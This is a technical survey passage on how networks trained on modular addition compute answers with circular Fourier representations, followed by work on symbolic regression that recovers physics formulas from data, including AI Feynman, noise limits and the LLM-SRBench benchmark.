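In Nanda and colleagues' reconstruction, the network places the numbers evenly around a circle. The number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. The frequency $k$ is a whole number, and it gives the number of trips round the circle it takes to count from 0 to $p$. On an ordinary clock, $k$ is 1. The network represents $a$ by the coordinates of its point, $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same for $b$. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the coordinates of the sum:

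$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The remainder takes care of itself, because $p$ steps lead back to the starting point. To score a possible answer $c$, the network uses a third identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

For each $c$, $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed numbers, so they can be weights, and the last step is only a weighted sum. The result is 1 for the right answer and less for every other. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the results, with some weight $\alpha_k$ for each:

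$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for $p=7$, $a=5$ and $b=4$. The sum is 9, so the answer should be 2. With $k=1$, each step is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°. The number 5 is at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.223, −0.975), and 4 is at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.901, −0.434). The first identity gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. The point (−0.223, 0.975) is at 102.9°, or two sevenths of a turn, which is the position of 2. The scores for all seven answers at each of the three possible frequencies are as follows.

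| Answer $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but only by a small margin. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, the neighbours of the right answer on the circle also score highly. With $p=113$ and a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and some wrong answer always scores 0.998, so a little noise could change which one the network picks. Different frequencies put different numbers next to each other, so they give high scores to different wrong answers. With the five frequencies that Nanda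 and colleagues found, equally weighted, the right answer scores 5 and no other scores more than 2.6.

### What was in the parameters

Activity throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased. This first clue suggested using a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. A list of 113 numbers may need 56 frequencies, but the network's table of inputs contained appreciable amounts of only six, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Most of the ReLU units also specialised in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a simple expression in waves of a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in their activity. With only its five weights fitted, the formula for the score accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores.

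A good fit doesn't prove that the network relies on these waves, so Nanda and colleagues removed them and measured the effect on the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent, so the rest was apparently noise. In another test, they blocked the ten combinations of ReLU units (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) that carry the waves to the scores. The loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

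The waves also explain the late jump in accuracy. Throughout training, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the waves. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the wave mechanism grew steadily, while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. The memorised answers then faded, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. Weight decay seems to drive this process. It is a training setting that keeps shrinking the parameters, which favours solutions that work with smaller ones. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never generalised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. It adds that this account correctly predicted new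 effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalise.

Which frequencies a network uses depends on chance. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks without attention that started from small random weights. At first, every unit contains a mixture of all the frequencies, and they all grow. The frequency that starts out strongest, and whose input and output waves are best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate the unit.

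### Why it could be read

Modular addition has an exact symmetry. If $a$ goes up by 1, the right answer moves one place round the circle, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. Waves suit this symmetry because moving a wave along by one place keeps its frequency the same and changes its phase by a fixed angle. Fourier analysis is the standard mathematics of such shifts, so the right change of variables was already known. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same one-frequency units in networks trained on a generalised version of modular addition, where the waves match that task's symmetry.

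Modular arithmetic also has a finite table of answers, so researchers can test a network on every input left out of its training. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) gives this as a reason for using the task. The network that finds the second-largest number has no complete table because its inputs can take any value.

Symbolic regression wouldn't have found this mechanism. If the search can use the remainder operation, the shortest formula for the network's answers is $(a+b) \bmod 113$, which describes the learned function perfectly but contains no angles. Nanda and colleagues had to examine the network's internal parts to find out how it computes the answers.

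### Clocks and pizzas

The identities for adding angles require the network to multiply $\cos(wa)$ by $\cos(wb)$, and ReLU layers don't multiply easily. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and described an alternative that avoids the multiplication. They trained networks with $p=59$, in some of which they fixed the attention layer so that it always mixed the two inputs equally. These networks take the midpoint between the two points on the circle, which is

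$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same remainder have midpoints on one line through the centre. The lines for different answers cut the disc into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza. The midpoint is at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite if the factor in front is negative. Doubling the angle fixes both problems, and absolute values are enough to do it, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Two ReLU units make an absolute value. The score at each frequency is then

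$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The Pizza method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. When Zhong and colleagues left one such network with a single circle, it got only 32.8 per cent of the pairs right. Using several circles makes up for this, because numbers opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. For single circles from this network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Networks with ordinary attention resembled Clocks more closely, but which method a network resembled also depended on its width.

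Many of the networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34 per cent met Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion for arranging the numbers in circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later study. So the trigonometric account is a very good explanation of some networks that do modular addition, but we can't assume it applies to the rest without checking.

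Even in the well-understood networks, the ReLU layer had remained something of a black box. Researchers knew what went in and what came out. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out what happens in between for the Pizza. Each unit's input is a wave shifted by some angle $\phi$, and its output weights form a wave shifted by $2\phi$. The shifts are spread roughly evenly round the circle, so adding up the units approximates an integral:

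$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Each unit supplies one thin rectangle of the area under a curve.

He and colleagues found further evidence that the exact shape of the ReLU isn't important. After training a network with $p=23$, they replaced the ReLU with other functions. Squaring and absolute value kept the accuracy at 100 per cent, but $x$ and $x^3$ reduced it to about 4 per cent, which is chance level. The mechanism apparently needs a function that treats positive and negative inputs at least partly alike. With squaring, they could calculate the scores exactly for an idealised network that has every frequency and evenly spread shifts. The scores peak at the right answer, with false peaks half as high at $2a$ and $2b$. For $p=7$, $a=5$ and $b=4$, the true peak is at 2 and the false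 ones are at 3 and 1.

### One method or several?

The Clock and the Pizza may not be separate methods in practice. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal geometry of hundreds of trained networks. Networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable, and both contained the Pizza's disc of midpoints. One of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks also had this disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Yip and colleagues also found that the scores of their main Pizza network fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (explaining 98 per cent of the variation against 86), because weaker waves at double the frequency compensated where the Pizza method is unreliable.

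*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) offers one account of all these networks, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. This old theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a set, and the sets have one member in common. A prime such as 113 can't be split into factors like this, but each frequency similarly picks out a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the groups for several frequencies overlap at the right answer.

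This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound on this number that grows with the logarithm of $p$. For $p=113$, four frequencies picked at random have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above every other by a tenth of the maximum score. For a $p$ ten thousand times larger, the same bound gives only twelve. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically.

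These accounts describe the same waves and the same shape for the scores, and differ mainly on how the network combines the two inputs. Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one mechanism or two depends on how detailed the description is. "Narrow down the answer with several circles" covers both, but leaves out what the ReLU layer does.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. The two networks count as equivalent if the internal activity of one is as similar to the other's variants as to its own. They tested this on hand-built networks that use six known methods to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly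 once. Four of the methods sort the list and two count. The test distinguished all six, but the sorting methods had an average similarity of 0.43 with one another and only 0.01 with the counting methods. Whether two networks share a mechanism therefore seems to be a matter of degree, which would fit the Clock and the Pizza well.

A single network may also have more than one valid explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks that compute simple yes/no functions and are small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and some circuits had several interpretations. An explanation can therefore pass the usual tests without being the only one that does.

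### From explanation to proof

We can test how much an explanation captures by using it to prove something about the network without running every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for a different task, finding the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible lists proves its exact accuracy, while a proof based on what its parts do can cover many lists at once. The averages for 151 networks show how much computation this saves and how much lower the proven accuracy is.

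| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into parts and check each one | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use more of the explanation of the parts | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof makes an impressive trade, cutting the computation by a factor of about four million for a loss of less than five percentage points. The third proof's trade is much less attractive. Gross and colleagues attribute this to small irregularities that the explanation leaves out. These do little harm when the network runs, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way.

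For modular addition, Yip and colleagues proved a bound on the error of the ReLU layer, not on the network's accuracy. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of parameters in the layer and doesn't require trying every pair of inputs. In their main network, it guarantees that the sum over units differs from the ideal integral by at most 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. The actual error is only 3 to 5 per cent. Although the bound is ten or more times larger than the actual error, it is still informative, whereas a bound of 100 per cent or more would not be. It is loose mainly because they had no efficient way to show how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel. With $p=59$ there are only 3,481 pairs, so a network this small doesn't need a shortcut. The gap between the bound and the actual error is more useful as a measure of what the explanation still lacks.

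A failed proof can also reveal a wrong explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied one explanation to 100 networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. A proof based on this explanation guaranteed an accuracy near 100 per cent for about half of the networks and guaranteed nothing for the rest. Many of the rest departed from the explanation in identifiable ways.

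### Knowing what to look for

A network whose 227,000 parameters look random one by one can still follow a simple rule through a readable mechanism, but finding it requires the right way of looking at them. Modular multiplication is an example. Earlier researchers applied the ordinary Fourier transform to networks trained on multiplication and reported that they used "all frequencies", with no clear pattern. But multiplication becomes addition when each number is replaced by an exponent. For $p=7$, the powers of 3 from $3^0$ to $3^5$ leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 when divided by 7. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their exponents, 2 and 3, to get $3^5$, which leaves the remainder 5, as 12 does. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reorders the numbers by exponent and uses waves in that order to analyse a transformer trained on multiplication.

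More recent methods depend less on a good guess. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) notes that earlier work on modular addition had to guess the mechanism and then design tests for it. The paper's automated method found rotations inside three networks trained with $p=53$ without assuming they would be there. To interpret the rotations, a person still has to know that turning a circle is a way to add remainders.

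## Physics equations as tests for formula-finding programs

Symbolic regression would have missed the circles in the modular-addition network and returned only the rule for adding remainders. That is often enough, because a scientist who trains a network on measurements usually wants to know the law behind them, not how the network computes it. Physics is convenient for testing programs that look for such laws because its textbooks contain many short formulas and the tester already knows the answer.

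In *AI Feynman*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) tested their program on 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, each with one to nine inputs. For each equation, they gave the program a table of 100,000 rows, with random input values and the resulting output, but not the formula. The program had to do more than fit the data closely; its answer had to be algebraically identical to the original, so that subtracting one from the other gives exactly zero.

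### Splitting a formula into parts

The most direct search tries every string of symbols, shortest first. With ten symbols to choose from, there are $10^{12}$ strings of length 12, and a computer that tests a million per second needs eleven and a half days to test them all. If the formula is a product of two parts that have six symbols each and no inputs in common, a program that can search for each part separately has only two million strings to test, which takes two seconds. The hard part is finding such a split without knowing the formula.

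AI Feynman starts with the units, which must match on both sides of a physical equation. This requirement rules out most formulas before any search begins. In this test, Newton's law of gravitation has nine inputs: the constant $G$, two masses, and three coordinates for each body. A force has the same units as $Gm_1^2/x_1^2$, so the program divides the force by that quantity and replaces the nine inputs with six ratios without units, such as $m_2/m_1$.

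The program then tries to find the formula directly by fitting polynomials of degree up to four and running the search through strings of symbols for a limited time. It repeats both after applying a simple function, such as a square root or a reciprocal, to the output.

If neither attempt works, the program trains a network with six hidden layers to predict the output, because the table rarely contains the comparisons that would reveal structure. For example, if a formula depends on two inputs only through their difference, adding the same amount to both doesn't change the output. Hardly any two rows of a random table differ in exactly this way, but the program can run the network on any inputs. For gravity, this test shows that only the differences between the bodies' $y$ coordinates and between their $z$ coordinates matter, which leaves four inputs.

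Another test looks for products. If $f(x,y)$ is a function of $x$ times a function of $y$, then a change in $x$ multiplies $f$ by the same factor whatever $y$ is. For any fixed values $p$ and $q$, this means that

$$f(x,y)=f(p,y)\times\frac{f(x,q)}{f(p,q)}.$$

For example, let $f=x^2(y+1)$, with $p=2$ and $q=3$. At $x=4$ and $y=5$, the right-hand side is $24\times64/16=96$, which equals $f(4,5)$. For $f=x+y$, the same calculation gives 9.8 instead of 9, so that function isn't a product. The network only approximates the function, so the program accepts a split if the typical mismatch is less than ten times the network's error.

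For gravity the test succeeds, and the remaining problem falls into two factors:

$$a\times\frac{1}{(b-1)^2+g^2+h^2}.$$

Here $a$ is the ratio of the masses, $b$ is $x_2/x_1$, and $g$ and $h$ are the two differences divided by $x_1$. The program runs its full procedure again on each factor. The left factor is already a polynomial, and the other becomes one when the program takes its reciprocal. The whole calculation took about 100 minutes.

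Nobody reads the network's parameters at any stage. The program uses the network only to predict values that nobody measured, so finding a readable formula for the target function doesn't require understanding how the network works internally.

AI Feynman found all 100 formulas, while Eureqa, the best commercial program at the time, found 71. Udrescu and Tegmark had tuned their program on these formulas, so for a fairer test they picked 20 harder ones from more advanced textbooks. AI Feynman found 18 and Eureqa found 3. One of AI Feynman's two failures was a formula for the power of gravitational waves, which can be split into a product. The network was too inaccurate for the program to detect this, and searching for the whole formula at once would have taken about two years.

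The other failure, a formula from electrostatics, would have taken about 100 times the age of the universe to find. Much of that time was due to notation. The formula contains a factor of $4\pi$, which takes seven symbols to write but disappears if one uses Coulomb's constant. It also contains squares, for which the program had no symbol. Udrescu and Tegmark write that the same search could have found the formula quickly with Coulomb's constant and a symbol for squaring. The choice of operations therefore determines both whether a function has a short formula and whether a program can find it in time.

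### Why physical formulas tend to be short

The method relies on properties that most functions don't have. Udrescu and Tegmark list six: known units, low-degree polynomials, composition from a few elementary functions, smoothness, symmetry and separability. They add that nobody fully understands why these properties are so common in physics. Lin and colleagues offer a partial explanation.

Their argument concerns the Hamiltonian, the function that gives a system's energy and from which its behaviour follows. In physics it is usually a polynomial of degree two to four. One reason is that a low-degree polynomial approximates any smooth function well if the system stays close to a resting state. Another is that the higher-degree terms tend to become negligible at scales large enough that a system's microscopic details blur together.

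Locality and symmetry then remove most of the terms. Locality means that things directly affect only their immediate surroundings. Suppose a microphone records the air pressure at 1,000 successive moments. A general polynomial of degree two in these pressures has 501,501 coefficients. If each pressure interacts only with the ones just before and after it, a few thousand remain. If the rule is also the same at every moment, which is a symmetry, only a handful remain.

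Lin and colleagues also point out that nature often produces complicated data in a series of simple steps. About ten numbers, such as the density of dark matter, describe the universe as a whole. They determine how matter was clumped in the early universe, which shapes the faint radiation that reaches us from that time. A satellite that maps this radiation collects around a trillion measurements, but physicists can describe every step in a few articles and computer programs.

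This explains well why the rules are short, but the consequences of a short rule may still have no short formula. For example, a pendulum's Hamiltonian fits on one line, but its exact period requires an elliptic integral. Likewise, the steps that lead to the satellite's measurements form a short procedure, not a closed-form expression.

When a model has no convenient exact formula, a search may still find a short one that is nearly right. *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (Kunjir, Popova and colleagues, 2026) examines the force needed to stretch a long flexible molecule such as DNA. The standard model has no convenient exact formula for this force, and a widely used approximation is wrong by up to 17 per cent. The search found a formula whose error never exceeds 0.05 per cent. This formula is very useful to an engineer, but it summarises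 the behaviour of a known model and is not a newly discovered law.

The simplicity also depends on which quantities people record. Lin and colleagues give the example of a magnet whose atoms follow a simple local rule. If the data leave out some of the atoms, the relationship among the rest generally becomes complicated. If the instruments record an arbitrary function of the atoms' states, the result is "generally … a mess". The argument is weaker still outside physics. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that low polynomial order is not the property that matters for recognising a dog from pixels.

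### A selected sample

Textbook equations are a biased sample of the relationships in nature, because physicists teach equations that are short and useful, and textbooks leave out relationships that nobody could write down. Udrescu and Tegmark preferred the more complicated equations in the lectures, but they excluded any with derivatives or integrals, and they chose the 20 extra equations partly because they were famous.

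Earlier physicists had also solved much of the problem by identifying the variables. Each table contained exactly the inputs its formula needed, including quantities such as mass, charge and temperature, which took centuries to define. Constants were inputs too, so the gravity table has rows with different values of $G$, although nobody can vary $G$ in a real experiment. AI Feynman still found 93 of the 100 formulas without using units. It relied more on the network instead, using it six times for the gravity formula.

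Another published set of test formulas better indicates how much the program depends on the formulas coming from physics, because most of the set are arbitrary combinations of elementary functions. AI Feynman found 66.7 per cent of these and Eureqa 48.9 per cent. Udrescu and Tegmark attribute AI Feynman's lower score here than on the physics equations to these formulas' lack of symmetry and separability.

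Later tests gave programs less help. For a 2022 competition, de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues made tables with 20 inputs, only ten of which affected the output (*Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science*, 2023). In other tables, they included traps in the form of ready-made combinations of inputs that would have been very useful if they hadn't contained noise.

The test includes only phenomena that have a short formula, so a score of 100 out of 100 is no evidence about how many phenomena have one. This selection is a much weaker objection to the claim that symmetry and separability make formulas findable, because that claim compares formulas that have these properties with formulas that don't.

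### What NP-hardness rules out

Researchers had long assumed that symbolic regression is hard in general. Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved it in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, where "NP-hard" means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

Their proof uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether coins of given values, with as many of each as needed, can make an exact total. Virgolin and Pissis turn this into a symbolic regression problem with a single row of data, where the inputs are the coin values and the output is the total. The formula can use only addition and must fit exactly. For coins worth 6, 9 and 20, the formula $x_1+x_2+x_2+x_3$ gives a total of 44, but no formula gives 43. A program that could always find the best-fitting formula quickly could therefore solve every coin problem quickly. They also show that the proof still works when constants are allowed, because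 an extra row of zeros forces any added constant to be zero.

The theorem is about the worst case, and its worst cases don't resemble scientific problems. Scientists don't try to infer a law from one measurement, and the coin puzzle is only difficult when the numbers are very large. Virgolin and Pissis also ask for the best fit at any length, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the search for a short formula. It leaves open whether the formulas that occur in physics are hard to find, and AI Feynman found dozens of them in under a minute each. On the usual assumption about NP-complete problems, the theorem does rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to work on every table of data, so a program that succeeds quickly must be using something special about its problems.

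### When noise hides the formula

Noise is a more serious obstacle, because unlimited computing power doesn't overcome it. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, asked when the data alone are enough to single out the formula that generated them. They score a formula by its description length, the amount of information needed to write down the formula and the data's deviations from it. The formula with the shortest description length is the most plausible.

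The true formula has to compete with very simple wrong ones. The simplest is a constant, which costs almost nothing to write down but leaves large departures. The true formula beats the constant as long as it saves more on the departures than it costs in extra length, which works out as

$$\frac{N}{2}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{v}{s^2}\right) > \Delta+\frac{k-1}{2}\ln N.$$

The left-hand side is the saving, where $N$ is the number of measurements, $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $v$ is the variance of the true formula's output over the range of the data. The right-hand side is the penalty, where $\Delta$ is the extra length of the true formula, in natural-logarithm units, and $k$ is the number of constants to be fitted.

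For example, suppose $\Delta$ is 10, the formula has three constants, and its output has a standard deviation of 1. With 100 measurements, the true formula ranks below the constant formula once the noise exceeds about 1.7. With 400 measurements the limit is about 3.5, and with 10,000 it is about 16. Enough data can therefore make up for any fixed amount of noise, but doubling the tolerable noise takes roughly four times as much data.

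In simulations, the change was abrupt. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues generated 40 sets of 100 measurements from one formula at each of many noise levels. Up to a noise of about 0.6, the true formula always had the shortest description. Above that, other formulas had shorter descriptions for some of the data sets, and above 2 they did for nearly all of them. From about 3 upwards, most of the formulas rated plausible in their search were constants or similarly trivial. Near the transition, many quite different formulas describe the same data about equally well (*Bayesian symbolic regression*, 2025).

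They conclude that above the limit no method can recover the true formula. This follows from probability theory and a prior assumption about which formulas are likely, which they based on a collection of existing equations. But the conclusion applies only to methods that work from the data alone. Someone who also has a theory or a second kind of experiment may still be able to pick the right formula.

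The inequality also gives only an upper limit on the noise, because it compares the true formula with a constant, the weakest possible alternative. A simpler formula that is nearly right can be the better choice at much lower noise. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) presents an improved version of the program that returns an accuracy-complexity front instead of a single answer. For data on kinetic energy, the front contains both Einstein's formula and the school formula $mv^2/2$. Below a tenth of the speed of light the two differ by less than 1 per cent, so even slight noise could make the school formula the better description of a small data set.

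Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues also trained small neural networks on the same data. At high noise, both the networks and the best formula predicted new measurements as accurately as possible, even though the formula was wrong. At low noise, the formula kept improving but the networks did not, because they were limited by how well they could interpolate between data points. So if a network predicts well on noisy data and a search for a formula fails, that is weak evidence that no simple law exists.

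### All 120 equations

The 100 Feynman equations and the 20 harder ones became a standard test, and for years no program found all of them. In August 2026, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues reported in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* that their program, NestyNet-SR, had recovered all 120 exactly from noiseless data. It used 4,000 data points per equation instead of the 100,000 allowed, and typically took six minutes on a single processor core. Like AI Feynman, it received the units of every quantity.

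The general strategy is still to fit a network, look for structure and split. The main advance is a more accurate network whose slopes the program can calculate exactly. Slopes give sharper tests than comparisons between points. For instance, if $f$ is a sum of two parts with no inputs in common, then changing an input in one part has no effect on how steeply $f$ responds to an input in the other. In symbols, $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2=0$. If $f$ is a product, then

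$$f\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}.$$

An ordinary network's estimates of such second derivatives are too inaccurate for these tests to be reliable. On the benchmark equations, the new kind of network was typically hundreds of times more accurate.

An experiment by Ibata and colleagues shows how much splitting problems matters. They ran a new search component without the rest of the program, so it had to find each formula in one go. To make this easier, they gave it exact values of the function instead of a network's estimates. It found 34 of the 37 formulas with three inputs, 24 of the 32 with four, 13 of the 20 with five, and one of the ten with six. The version that splits problems found all of these without using that component.

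The results are weaker with noise. The table gives the number of equations recovered out of 120 for three ways of choosing the final formula. Noise is expressed as a percentage of the output's standard deviation.

| Noise | Standard choice | Strict test on unseen data | Strict test with extra searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 105 | 103 | 110 |
| 1% | 94 | 91 | 89 |
| 10% | 56 | 54 | 62 |

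These figures use a looser standard of success, under which an answer counts if it has the right form and refitting it to clean data would give the right constants. The extra searches also use more data and five to eight times as much computation. Even so, the results are a clear improvement on the original AI Feynman, which recovered a little under half of its 100 equations with 1 per cent noise and could recover the equation for gravity only with noise of 0.001 per cent or less.

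At 10 per cent noise, with thousands of data points, the true formula is clearly better than a constant. The failures must therefore come from simpler formulas that are nearly right, or from searches that missed the answer. Both probably contribute. The strict test rejects any formula that isn't demonstrably better than a simpler one, and it usually recovers slightly fewer equations than the standard choice. But extra searching raised the total from 54 to 62, so the original search had missed some of the formulas.

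### Formulas remembered from training

Language models offer a different way to search. Given a description of the problem, a model can generate formulas that a scientist might try, then revise them based on how well they fit the data. This method is hard to test because a model trained on physics textbooks may reproduce a memorized Feynman equation as soon as it is given the variable names.

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *LLM-SRBench*, a set of 239 problems, to prevent this. For 111 of them, they solved a Feynman equation for a different variable. For example, the relativistic mass formula $m=m_0/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$ could become a problem whose answer is the speed, $v=c\sqrt{1-m_0^2/m^2}$. The physics is the same, but the equation is rarely printed in that form. They kept the new equations about as long as the old ones and dropped any that a model could guess without seeing data.

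The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. The rate of a chemical reaction might include the standard term $-kA^2$, where $A$ is a concentration, plus an unfamiliar one such as $kA^2/(1+\beta A^4)$. A language model made up the invented terms and judged whether they were new, and two human experts checked that the results were plausible.

The guard against memorisation seems to work. Without data, the best of the three models tested got only 7 per cent of the rearranged equations right. With data and up to 1,000 attempts per problem, the best method got 31.5 per cent. On the problems with invented terms, the best score was 28.1 per cent in materials science, the highest of any field, and under 10 per cent in physics. All three models were small or already old in 2025 (the best known was GPT-4o mini), so these scores are a poor guide to what language models can do at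 the end of 2026. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses the benchmark because it limits memorisation.

The gap between fitting the data and finding the correct formula is likely to be of more lasting interest. For half of the rearranged problems, one method produced formulas that stayed within 10 per cent of the right value at every test point, but only 6 per cent of its formulas were correct. Shojaee and colleagues also tested the formulas for the invented problems outside the range of the original data. All the methods did worse there, but those that had found more of the correct formulas tended to do better than the others.

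### Recovering a quantity but not its scale

So far the network's output has been the quantity that the formula describes. Many networks are instead classifiers, which only answer yes or no, and for these there may be no single right formula to recover. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients*, writes such a network as

$$F(x)=\operatorname{sigmoid}\bigl(\phi(g(x))\bigr).$$

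Here $g$ is a readable quantity that determines the network's output. $\phi$ is a reversible transformation that training happened to produce, and the sigmoid maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a network must classify whether a moving object's kinetic energy exceeds a certain value. It could compute $mv^2/2$ and compare it with a threshold. It would give the same answers if it computed the logarithm of the energy, its cube, or some other distorted version, and changed the threshold to match. A formula fitted directly to the network's output would also have to fit the distortion, which may have no short formula even though the energy does.

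Wetzel gets around this by fitting the direction in which a function rises fastest instead of its values. A reversible transformation changes how steep the function is but not this direction. For example, the energy $mv^2/2$ has slope $v^2/2$ with respect to $m$ and $mv$ with respect to $v$, so the ratio of the slopes is $v/(2m)$. The logarithm of the energy has slopes $1/m$ and $2/v$, which give the same ratio. The method therefore looks for a short formula whose direction of steepest rise matches the network's everywhere. Udrescu and Tegmark's group had already used the same fact in AI Feynman 2.0 to find intermediate quantities in ordinary formulas.

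The search may return $mv^2$, or $v\sqrt{m}$, or anything else that contains the same information. All of them fit the data equally well, so a person has to recognise the one that physicists call energy. The yes/no labels are a further limit because they fix only the boundary between the two answers. A network could in principle reach the right answers by using a quantity that agrees with energy only at the threshold. Wetzel's method would then return an equation that correctly describes the network but isn't equivalent to energy.

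Something similar can happen with measured quantities when the data are noisy. Ibata and colleagues tried NestyNet-SR on the rotation of real galaxies. The inputs were the accelerations that the visible gas and the visible stars should each cause, and the output was the acceleration that astronomers infer from how fast the galaxy rotates. They looked for a law of the form

$$g_{\text{obs}}=F(g_{\text{gas}}+\Upsilon\,g_{\text{stars}}),$$

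where $\Upsilon$ is a constant that converts starlight into mass. The data gave a value of 0.56 for it, with an uncertainty of 0.14, and models of stars independently suggest about 0.5. A curve fitted through this one combined quantity predicted the accelerations in 14 galaxies kept out of the search to within a factor of about 1.35, while a network free to use the two inputs in any way was typically off by a factor of about 4.5. The program could not settle the formula for $F$, however. Five different candidates fitted the 14 galaxies about equally well, so Ibata and colleagues report a family of formulas instead of choosing one.

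## Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

The formula-finding programs in the previous section worked from tables that already listed the force in every row. Astronomers can't measure the force on a planet directly. They record where it is, and Newton had to work out the law from the motion. Several groups have since trained networks on planetary motion and looked for the law of gravity in the result, with very different outcomes. The law itself fits on one line. The acceleration of body $i$ is

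$$\vec a_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{G\,m_j}{r_{ij}^2}\,\hat r_{ij},$$

where $m_j$ is the mass of another body, $r_{ij}$ is the distance to it, and $\hat r_{ij}$ is an arrow of length one that points towards it.

### A network with a place for the force

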